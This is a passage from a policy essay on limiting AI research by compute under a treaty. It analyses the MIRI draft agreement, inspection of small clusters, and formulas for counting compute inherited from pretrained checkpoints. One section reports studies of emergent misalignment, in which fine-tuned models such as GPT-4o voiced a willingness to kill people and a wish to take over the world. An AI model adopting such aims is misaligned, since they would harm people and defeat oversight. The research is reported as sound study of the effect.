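*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, choosing between them token by token. The trained model supplied the next token wherever the two preferred different ones, at about 4 per cent of positions, and the base wrote everything else. On 120 AIME problems, the base alone scored 10.0 per cent, the trained model 19.3 and the combination 18.4. Forcing the base to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. When the base began the same way and always used its own top choice at the disputed positions, it reached 14.7 per cent, still below the combination. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model some decisions that the base would not have made, though the base could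 handle most of the reasoning between them.

Newer evidence supports the other side. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can join simple skills into chains of reasoning that the base model would not produce. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Their experiment shows that training can extend what a model can solve, but the method relied on a teacher, so the result also inherits the compute used to train that teacher.

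DeepSeek's comparison of reinforcement learning with distillation supports the same conclusion. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and the model solved 47.0 per cent of AIME 2024. The distilled model of the same size solved 72.6 per cent. On a programming test, the two models scored 40.2 and 57.2 respectively. A model of that size could evidently have the extra ability, but reinforcement learning alone did not produce it. R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's own base model of 671 billion parameters, solved 77.9 per cent of AIME 2024.

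Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, whether it adds ability or draws it out, so the dispute matters less for a research ceiling than it might seem. Test experiment 2 would almost certainly produce a much weaker model if its base had been trained with a hundredth of the compute. The studies cannot show whether the base still sets the limit when most of the total compute goes into later training, as reportedly happened with Composer 2.5. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, apart from DeepSeek's own, and most had far less reinforcement learning than companies now use.

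### Phenomena that may appear only in large models

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour on many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4o then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked about other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen programming model with 32 billion parameters. The effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the flaws as teaching material.

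Later reproductions suggest that emergent misalignment can be studied without a frontier model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training on risky financial advice, even with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, cites rates of up to 10 per cent in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models after training on bad advice about extreme sports. The text models in the Llama 3.2 family have only 1 and 3 billion parameters. For comparison, Betley and colleagues originally found rates of 20 per cent on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

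The largest replication so far seems to contradict this. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (235 billion) showed it both times, three showed it once, and seven never did. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

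Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. The small models became misaligned after training on bad advice about finance or sport, while Schreiber and Goldstein used code. They cite an earlier study in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42 per cent after bad medical advice. An 8-billion-parameter model in the same family showed 0 to 9 per cent on the medical data. So small models can show the effect when the training data is more openly harmful, but larger models show it more strongly and after subtler data. Schreiber and Goldstein also used a different definition, requiring a statistically significant gap from the copy trained on secure code, while the other studies counted misaligned answers.

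The correlation is also weaker evidence about compute than about size, because it uses total rather than active parameters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, so the figure of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate.

On the present evidence, the existence of emergent misalignment passes the counterfactual test, but its strength after training on insecure code does not. A small model is probably enough for studying what happens inside a misaligned model, but finding out how likely a frontier model is to go wrong after ordinary fine-tuning requires testing a frontier model. Such a test takes little own compute. Schreiber and Goldstein made one pass over 5,400 examples, and if each example had 1,000 tokens, the same run on the reference checkpoint would take 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about a tenth of test experiment 1.

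Researchers can repeat and vary an experiment more easily on small models. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of safe advice corrected their misaligned model and protected it from further bad advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A single run on a frontier model could have led to the same mistaken conclusion.

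### Showing that a method still works at scale

A new training method may do well on a small model and fail on a large one, or the reverse. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured how the benefit of several innovations changes with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the type of network that language models used before transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of about 350.

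Most of the other changes tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the compute, and the saving stayed about the same at every size. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all the changes achieved only 7.9x.

An experimenter with little compute would therefore have correctly picked the transformer, but would have badly underestimated its value. A method that loses on small models and wins on large ones would be a bigger problem. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility without giving an example, but Khatri and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where some methods that led early had a lower performance ceiling.

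Scher cites a 2025 interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior researchers at Google, as evidence that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. The interview is testimony rather than measurement, and companies rarely publish their failures, so outsiders can't tell how many ideas fail this way.

DeepSeek has published one case in which experiments on small models gave a false negative. Before R1, it tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. The same approach worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek advises others to use large models when testing it. However, a small model that had already learned the right material could also benefit. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached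 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, against 7.9 per cent for the standard fine-tuned version.

How much an existing checkpoint helps in testing a method at scale depends on the stage of training that the method changes. To test a new network design, a researcher has to pretrain a large model with it, and an existing checkpoint is little help because its weights fit the old design. The experiment itself then uses enough compute to exceed a ceiling. A researcher with a new fine-tuning method can develop it on a small model and then try it on the reference checkpoint using 3 × 10^19 FLOP, because someone else has already done the pretraining. Fine-tuning methods still take a lot of compute to test only if they need long runs of reinforcement learning.

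### Post-training gains expressed as extra pretraining

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for improvements made after pretraining, called compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

Their example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained with about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, and it used about 0.1 per cent of the original training compute.

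Post-training gains multiply the compute that went into the base model, so the result still depends on scale, even though the ratio makes post-training look almost independent of it. Suppose a technique is equivalent to multiplying any model's compute by 20. The model with 100 times less compute than the reference checkpoint would then have the equivalent of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, only a fifth of what the reference checkpoint has without any improvement. Davidson and colleagues also note that such techniques often work only once a model is large enough, in which case the small model would gain less than a factor of 20.

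A gain on one test is also a poor guide to gains on others. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no improvement on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, ran no experiments of their own, and placed little confidence in any single figure.

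Post-training no longer takes a negligible share of the compute. Reasoning models also perform better on many kinds of problem. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to such models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though the models also cost much more to run. Yang's results show that a reasoning model's score depends on how many tokens it may write, so the size of the gain now depends on that limit too.

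Gundlach and colleagues found a deeper problem, which is that the gain varies with the amount of compute and the model chosen for comparison. By their estimate, a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the weights for each token, would appear to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series would show a constant twofold advantage.

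It has also become hard to find a model without any post-training in its history. DeepSeek reports that the web pages it used to pretrain R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such text already has some of the benefit that the comparison is supposed to isolate. For these reasons, compute-equivalent gain would be a poor basis for a legal limit, though it is still useful as a rough way to show that a technique that uses little compute had a large effect.

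### Better models and transferable knowledge

Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 produced both a better model and knowledge that other people can apply to other models. The model owed its ability to Qwen's pretraining and Gemini's solutions, but anyone who read the paper could use its finding that 1,000 well-chosen examples work about as well as 59,000.

A research ceiling is mainly meant to stop knowledge of better training methods from growing and spreading, because better methods would gradually undo a limit on training runs. A discovery that halves the compute for pretraining helps everyone who trains a model afterwards, while fine-tuning the reference checkpoint into a better model does not reduce the compute needed for the next pretraining run.

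The ceiling mainly targets knowledge about how to pretrain more efficiently, but much of that knowledge comes from experiments that train small models from scratch and inherit no compute, such as test experiment 6. Better models depend heavily on inherited compute, but they are not the ceiling's main target. Knowledge about post-training depends partly on inherited compute, since a researcher may discover a method on a small model and need a large one only to confirm it.

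Distillation weakens the distinction further. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are neither a model nor a general insight, but anyone who has the file can use it to raise a small model's performance well above what reinforcement learning alone achieved. The total compute behind the result is still large, but little of it remains to be used, and under a halt that remainder is what matters to someone trying to stay below a limit.

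A better model can also produce knowledge by doing research. Scher expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. One of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue is preventing the development of models that can do this work. If low-compute training could turn a frontier checkpoint into a competent researcher, even a ceiling meant only to limit knowledge would have to cover that training.

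## Counting only the experiment's own operations

The simplest research ceiling sets a threshold T and restricts any experiment with

own compute > T.

Own compute includes all the operations the experiment itself requires, including those used to generate text during reinforcement learning and to run a teacher model in distillation. It excludes the compute used to train any existing checkpoint, whether that was 10^19 or 10^25 FLOP.

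With T at 10^22 FLOP, the rule restricts test experiment 6, which trains a small model from scratch, but none of the five experiments on the reference checkpoint. Lowering T to 10^21 also restricts the reinforcement learning experiment. The rule restricts the fine-tuning experiment only if T is below 3 × 10^19, the number of operations a single H100 performs in a day at 35 per cent of its rated speed. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement (May 2026), so a home computer would perform that many operations in three to ten days. A limit low enough to restrict the fine-tuning of a frontier model would therefore also restrict hobbyists who train tiny models at home.

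### The case for the rule

A researcher can calculate an experiment's own compute from the model's size and the number of tokens. Inherited compute depends on figures that the model's developer may keep secret, as Google and OpenAI have done with the sizes of Gemini and GPT-4o. Inspectors would also have trouble checking inherited compute, because they can measure what chips are doing now but would have to trust old records for a training run from three years ago.

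Banning an experiment also does not undo the computation used to train its checkpoint, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because the weights of many such models will be public, they think it is infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to stop people from heavily modifying them.

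The argument from irreversibility is weaker than it seems. A government cannot recall a released checkpoint, but it can still forbid a company or a university to experiment on it. The better reasons for ignoring inherited compute are practical, because the experiment's own compute is easier to calculate and check.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how limits on own compute might work in an actual treaty. It imagines a coalition led by the United States and China, with a joint technical body to administer the rules. MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and has since revised it, but the May 2026 summary gives the same three limits:

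- above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement prohibits all training runs
- above 10^23 FLOP, it prohibits post-training
- above 10^22 FLOP, a training run needs approval and monitoring

Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. The technical body could change these numbers, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for up to thirty days.

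The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any training run that follows a model's pretraining, and any training of a model created before the agreement. Without the rule for older models, a developer could take an old checkpoint, describe the next 9 × 10^23 FLOP as continued pretraining, and claim the higher limit. The draft counts operations as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw total, whichever is higher, so less precise arithmetic does not lower the count. How to separate one run or experiment from another within a larger project remains unsettled.

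An operator seeking approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP has to submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must agree in writing before the run starts. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. MIRI explains that the list would include algorithms from before the agreement, while a newer one would be evidence that somebody had broken the separate ban on research.

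Models made before the agreement need their own limit because many of them have already passed 10^24 FLOP. Applying the general limit to their cumulative compute would prohibit any further training on them, and applying it only to new training would allow another 10^24 FLOP. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is between these options but still generous. On the reference checkpoint, it allows 167 billion tokens of fine-tuning, which is less than 1 per cent of the pretraining data, or 12.5 million reinforcement learning attempts of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 5.3 million attempts. If the approved list included reinforcement learning, a developer with permission could repeat all of that training on a base model that had used over three times as much compute as DeepSeek's.

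Up to 10^22 FLOP, no permission is necessary. This leaves room for 1.25 million attempts, or for 333 repetitions of test experiment 1.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly because models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. That reason applies to a model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the reference checkpoint adds 10^22 to the 1.2 × 10^25 already used to train it, so the harmlessness of small models is not evidence that the result is harmless. The limit then has to be justified on different grounds, namely that existing frontier models are not dangerous and that a modest amount of post-training will not make them so.

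MIRI asserted the first half of this about the models available when it set the limits, but added that they might be close to some dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, an agreement would have to control its use as well as its training. They also list an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning compute among the major risks to their agreement. The 10^22 limit could therefore be reasonable if a halt begins early but far too high if it begins after developers have trained much stronger models.

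### Whether a ban on content fills the gap

| Test experiment | Own compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^22 FLOP | Treatment under the draft's FLOP limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^19 | 0.3% | no approval needed |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^21 | 13% | no approval needed |
| 3. Ablation | 10^20 | 1% | not a training run |
| 4. Probing | 2 × 10^18 | 0.02% | no approval needed |
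| 5. Distillation | 2.5 × 10^20 | 2.5% | no approval needed |
| 6. Pretraining a small model | 1.1 × 10^22 | 108% | approval, with approved techniques only |

Ablation does not optimise any weights, so the limits would not apply to it even if it took a million times as much compute. Probing trains only a tiny classifier. In distillation, the limits might apply only to the student's training, which accounts for a fifth of the total compute. Test experiment 6 is just over the limit and would be under it with 550 billion tokens instead of 600 billion.

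Scher and colleagues did not expect limits on FLOP to be enough to control research. Article VIII of their draft also restricts research by its content, whatever its size. The article covers improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. It also covers training methods designed to evade the limits, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which it would monitor, and a prohibited class, which no member state could fund, host, teach or publish.

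An experiment of 10^18 FLOP can therefore be as illegal as one of 10^23. Whether the ban covers the first five test experiments depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. If a company runs test experiment 1 with a standard method to get a model that is better at mathematics, it has not improved any training method, so Article VIII does not appear to apply. If researchers instead use the same compute to compare ways of choosing the 1,000 solutions, as Muennighoff and colleagues did for s1, the experiment could well be restricted, because the draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models.

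The ban therefore covers new knowledge about training but not better models that people make with known methods. This suits the main purpose of a research ceiling, which is to keep better training methods from undermining the limit on training runs. But it leaves only the FLOP limits to restrict the better models, and fine-tuning on 50 million tokens uses too little compute to reach those limits.

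The ban also requires the kind of judgment that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. Someone has to decide, ideally before anyone tries a method, whether it would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce computation. Before the s1 experiment, no official could have known that 1,000 examples would do about as well as 59,000. Scher, who considers requiring researchers to register their plans in advance, notes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

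The closest legal precedent is the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", which can make a private person's own discovery a state secret. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb. The case might have reached the Supreme Court, but the government dropped it, so it is still undecided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. AI research would be harder to restrict in this way, since much of the relevant knowledge is already privately held.

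### What past researchers could have done under a cap

The best evidence on what a limit on an experiment's own compute would prevent comes from Barnett's study of 36 pretraining innovations, which were chosen because developers had used them, rather than for their citations. The study covers Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models on which those two build. Its FLOP totals include every model trained for the original papers, even for ablations. Barnett also measured hardware capacity, which is the combined speed of the chips the original researchers used.

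By Barnett's figures, a cap of 8 H100s would have left about half of the innovations possible, as would a cap at GPT-2's training compute. In 24 of the 36 cases, all the experiments in the paper together took less than 10^22 FLOP. Seven papers exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and none reached 10^24. The MIRI limits apply to single training runs, and most of these papers report several, so even more of the work would have gone ahead without approval than if the limits applied to each paper's total.

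The result for hardware is less certain because Barnett found the hardware capacity for only 23 innovations, 13 of which needed less than 8 H100s. Of the 13 innovations with unknown hardware, ten used more than 10^22 FLOP and probably ran on larger clusters, so the share that would have been possible under a hardware cap may be below half. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips could have run their experiments for longer.

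Caps on FLOP and caps on hardware also stop different research. ZeRO, for example, splits the memory that training requires across many chips. The method doesn't change the mathematics of training, so its developers only had to show that it ran. This took almost no FLOP but required a cluster equivalent to about 50 H100s. A cap of 8 H100s would have blocked the experiment, while a FLOP cap would have had no effect on it.

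Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, compute use grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and limits like MIRI's would affect much more research than they would have in the past. But part of the growth probably reflects how much hardware was available. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and look for innovations that take less compute to develop.

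Barnett lists several omissions, two of which matter especially for research on existing models. The first is research lineage, the compute behind the earlier work on which an innovation builds. Grouped-query attention is an example. When a transformer generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in many parallel sets, and grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several parts of the model share one set. Its developers tested this by converting existing checkpoints to the new design and training them a little further, rather than pretraining new models. Barnett's figure for the paper is 1.91 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the MIRI monitoring line.

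Barnett does not estimate the compute used to train the original checkpoints, but under almost any plausible assumption, including it moves grouped-query attention from below the monitoring line to above it. If the further training took 5 per cent as much compute as the original training, the checkpoints account for 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP and the total is 4 × 10^22, or 21 times Barnett's figure. At 10 per cent, the total is 2.1 × 10^22. The total stays above the 10^22 line unless the further training took nearly a quarter as much compute as the original.

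Lineage probably makes much less difference to most of the other innovations, because researchers usually test a new way of pretraining by pretraining a model. Barnett's other omission, post-training, is deliberate but more serious, because post-training research depends most on existing checkpoints. Barnett suggests that post-training innovations may take less compute to develop, since post-training itself has generally taken less, but warns that reinforcement learning could change this.

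Both tendencies are already visible. The fine-tuning run that produced s1 used 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about a ninth of what the transformer experiments used. The longest reinforcement learning run by Khatri and colleagues used at least 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thousand times as much as the transformer experiments. A catalogue of post-training innovations would probably include many that fit easily under a cap at GPT-2's compute and a few that far exceed it. If so, such a cap would permit more of the research on fine-tuning than the estimate of "about half" suggests.

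### What inspectors could see

Enforcing a limit in FLOP requires some way of observing computation, and the MIRI draft does this by limiting hardware. Any connected set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The current revision applies the same rule to any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Smaller clusters can stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

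Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which assumes the chips run at their full rated speed. At the 15 to 35 per cent of that speed that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining and fine-tuning, it takes three to seven weeks. Someone could therefore run test experiment 6 in a month or two on a cluster that inspectors never visit, and whether they sought the required approval would depend on their honesty.

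For experiments on the reference checkpoint, memory matters more than speed. At 8 bits per weight, its trillion parameters take one terabyte, so they fit on 16 H100s with 280 gigabytes to spare. That should be enough for probing, ablation and LoRA fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning, which needs roughly ten times as many chips, would have to happen in a declared facility.

The hardware limit therefore opens some research to inspection even though it falls below the FLOP limits. The full version of test experiment 1 uses 0.3 per cent of the compute that requires approval, but inspectors would have access to the building where it runs. Scher and colleagues included memory for a different reason, to stop people from spreading a prohibited training run over many small clusters. The LoRA version of test experiment 1, however, does not need a declared facility. On 16 H100s, it would take 1 to 2.5 hours,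 and the LoRA version of test experiment 2 would take 3.5 to 14 days.

Inspectors are unlikely to find every cluster of this size. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. In June 2026, Scher called the hardware behind about half of Barnett's innovations (8 H100s or fewer) "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find all such clusters.

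Inspectors can gather more evidence in a declared facility, where they can measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a declared computation to check that it gives the declared result. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can restrict a facility to running existing models. These methods work for a rule that forbids large training runs. For restricted research, Scher considers classifying what chips are doing from signs such as power draw, memory use and the user's identity. This could work if the agreement banned all new training, since the classifier would only have to tell training from other use. Scher warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce. An ordinary fine-tuning run and a test of a new fine-tuning method may differ by only a few lines of code.

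Scher also proposes reviewing training code. Anyone training on a monitored cluster, or at least anyone above the monitoring threshold, would submit their full training code, and inspectors or an automated system would check it for new methods. This would also limit what a group could gain from secret research elsewhere. A group using 16 hidden chips might discover a better pretraining method, but it would want a large cluster to train a large model with that method, and inspectors there would recognise the method as new. Scher considers this review one of the most valuable mechanisms available, though it cannot stop a group that both discovers and uses a method in secret.

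The review is much less of an obstacle to fine-tuning than to pretraining research. A pretraining discovery is of little use without a large cluster, but fine-tuning a frontier checkpoint starts with a model that someone else has already trained at scale, so sixteen hidden chips are enough to produce the improved model as well as the knowledge of how to improve it.

Inspectors who review only code can also miss improvements that come from data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 with ordinary fine-tuning, and the improvement came from their choice of examples. Inspectors would have to examine the data to notice this, and Scher says that improvements in data could be hard to define and detect. One option is to limit the amount of AI-written text in training data, but methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before inspectors could rely on them.

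Because small experiments are so hard to detect from hardware, Scher expects the best evidence of secret projects to come from whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work. There are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses informally that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If that is roughly right, an unenforceable limit on small experiments could still have a large effect. However, the guess applies to human researchers. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, and fewer people might report it.

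### Capping a company's total research compute

Some proposals limit all the compute that a company devotes to research, which avoids the need to judge single experiments. In the 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Felipe Calero argues that final training runs take only about 10 per cent of research and development compute, so limiting them does little to slow the experiments that produce better algorithms. Calero therefore puts the main cap on the total. Calero prefers not to restrict what companies, start-ups and academics may study, because doing so would be costly and politically difficult. A cap on total compute also makes it pointless to divide one large experiment into many small ones.

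*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers and for safety research, instead of a fixed cap on research. If a company had to spend at least 70 per cent on customers and 25 per cent on safety, for example, it would have at most 5 per cent left for making its models more capable. Independent auditors with wide access inside the company would check the shares. They would not need to decide which experiments concern safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Anything it discovered in that work about making models more capable would also help its competitors.

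Five per cent of a large company's compute is enough for tens of thousands of small experiments. At 35 per cent of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, 5 per cent of which is 5.5 × 10^25. With this allowance, the company could pretrain the reference checkpoint four times, or run the first five test experiments more than 30,000 times each. A company that had to choose between the two would have good reason to pretrain less and experiment more on the checkpoints it already owned. A tighter cap would strengthen that incentive, because the compute used to train an existing checkpoint does not count against the allowance.

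Calero's essay raises a similar problem when it considers letting companies trade compute permits, as they do carbon permits. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a FLOP in frontier research is not equivalent to a FLOP in a start-up. Operations can also differ in this way between experiments within one company. An operation used to fine-tune a frontier checkpoint can add far more to the resulting model's capability than one used to train a small model from scratch, but a cap on total operations counts them equally.

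Distillation also complicates minimum shares, because a company could have an outside customer generate training text with its model and then buy the text back. The computation would count as serving customers even though it was for research. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. The rule would apply to the large developers but not to an outside group that pays for a frontier model's answers and trains its own model on them. In test experiment 5, the teacher does four-fifths of the computation, and if it ran on the developer's chips, all of that would count toward the developer's 70 per cent.

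Both proposals concern companies with large data centres, where auditors can measure compute. Barnett's budget of 10^21 FLOP a month for each researcher or developer would also apply to smaller groups. It would require either a central authority that allocates cloud computing or chips that count their own operations. One month's budget would cover 33 runs of test experiment 1 or ten of test experiment 3. The full version of test experiment 2 would exceed the monthly budget by about 30 per cent, but a version using LoRA would fit within it. Test experiment 6 would use eleven months' budget.

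## Adding the compute inherited from pretraining

A ceiling on own compute ignores the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that produced the reference checkpoint. Regulators could correct this by including inherited compute in the calculation. At least three formulas would do so, each restricting an experiment when the left side exceeds a set limit:

- cumulative: own + inherited > T
- relative: own ÷ inherited > r
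- discounted: own + λ × inherited > T

T is a number of FLOP, as before, and r is a ratio. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the inherited compute counts. The discounted formula matches the rule on own compute alone when λ is 0 and the cumulative rule when λ is 1.

### The cumulative formula

Under the cumulative formula, probing the reference checkpoint comes to 1.2 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and the reinforcement learning experiment comes to 1.2 × 10^25 + 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. These totals differ by about one part in 10,000. Nobody would set T precisely enough to fall between them, so the size of the experiment has no practical effect on whether it is legal, and the rule amounts to a ban on experiments on any checkpoint trained above T.

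With T at 10^22, that ban reaches far below the frontier. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 72 times the limit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain estimates for eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so all eight would be off limits too. Raising T to 10^23 would help only a little. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than that, and another 126 that might have been.

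A much higher threshold causes a different problem. T has to be above 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to permit even one probing run on the reference checkpoint, but that would also let anyone pretrain a new model of the same scale. No single value of T can therefore permit research on a frontier model while forbidding people to train one. A government could set separate thresholds for an experiment's own compute and for the cumulative total, but the second would be a limit, expressed in FLOP, on which models researchers could use.

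### The relative formula

A ratio looks like a fairer way to compare a small change with the model it alters. For fine-tuning, most of the terms cancel:

(6 × active parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × active parameters × pretraining tokens) = new tokens ÷ pretraining tokens.

The relative formula therefore limits an experiment's tokens as a share of the tokens used in pretraining. Test experiment 1 uses 50 million tokens, and pretraining used 20 trillion, so the ratio is 2.5 × 10^-6. In reinforcement learning, the compute ratio is a third higher for the same number of tokens, because each token takes 8 FLOP per active parameter instead of 6.

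If the limit is a fraction r of a checkpoint's pretraining compute, researchers may use more compute on checkpoints that took more to train. If r is one third, a figure the European Commission uses, the limit is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4 × 10^24 for the reference checkpoint. For a checkpoint trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is 3.3 × 10^25, enough to pretrain the reference checkpoint more than twice. Lowering r reduces all these limits by the same factor. If r is 10^-4, test experiment 2 is just over the limit, at 1.07 × 10^-4. It would be allowed if the developer had pretrained the checkpoint on 22 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The rule would therefore become looser as models became more capable, although it is meant to restrain work on the most capable ones.

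The formula also fails when an experiment inherits no compute, as in test experiment 6, because it then requires dividing by zero. If regulators treat the result as infinite, they forbid a student from training a toy model on a laptop, but if they exempt such cases, they leave pretraining unlimited. A relative rule can therefore supplement a limit on an experiment's own compute but can't replace it.

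### The discounted formula

The discounted formula has the opposite tendency, since a more heavily trained checkpoint leaves less room for the experiment. With T at 10^22, work on the reference checkpoint is possible only if

λ × 1.2 × 10^25 < 10^22,

which means that λ must be below about 8 × 10^-4. Suppose regulators choose 5 × 10^-4. The reference checkpoint then uses up 6 × 10^21 FLOP of the limit before any work begins. The remaining 4 × 10^21 is enough for three runs of test experiment 2 or 133 of test experiment 1. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the researcher would have 9.6 × 10^21 left.

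The allowance reaches zero when pretraining compute reaches T ÷ λ, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even probing a model above that level is illegal. The most heavily trained closed models of late 2026 probably already exceed it. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute would rise from the reference checkpoint's level to 2 × 10^25 FLOP in under four months.

| Test experiment | Cumulative (FLOP) | Relative | Discounted, λ = 5 × 10^-4 (FLOP) |
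|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^-6 | 6.0 × 10^21 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 7.3 × 10^21 |
| 3. Ablation | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^-6 | 6.1 × 10^21 |
| 4. Probing | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 6.0 × 10^21 |
| 5. Distillation | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| 6. Pretraining a small model | 1.1 × 10^22 | undefined | 1.1 × 10^22 |

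(The student in test experiment 5 is the 8-billion-parameter model, so the experiment inherits the pretraining of both teacher and student.)

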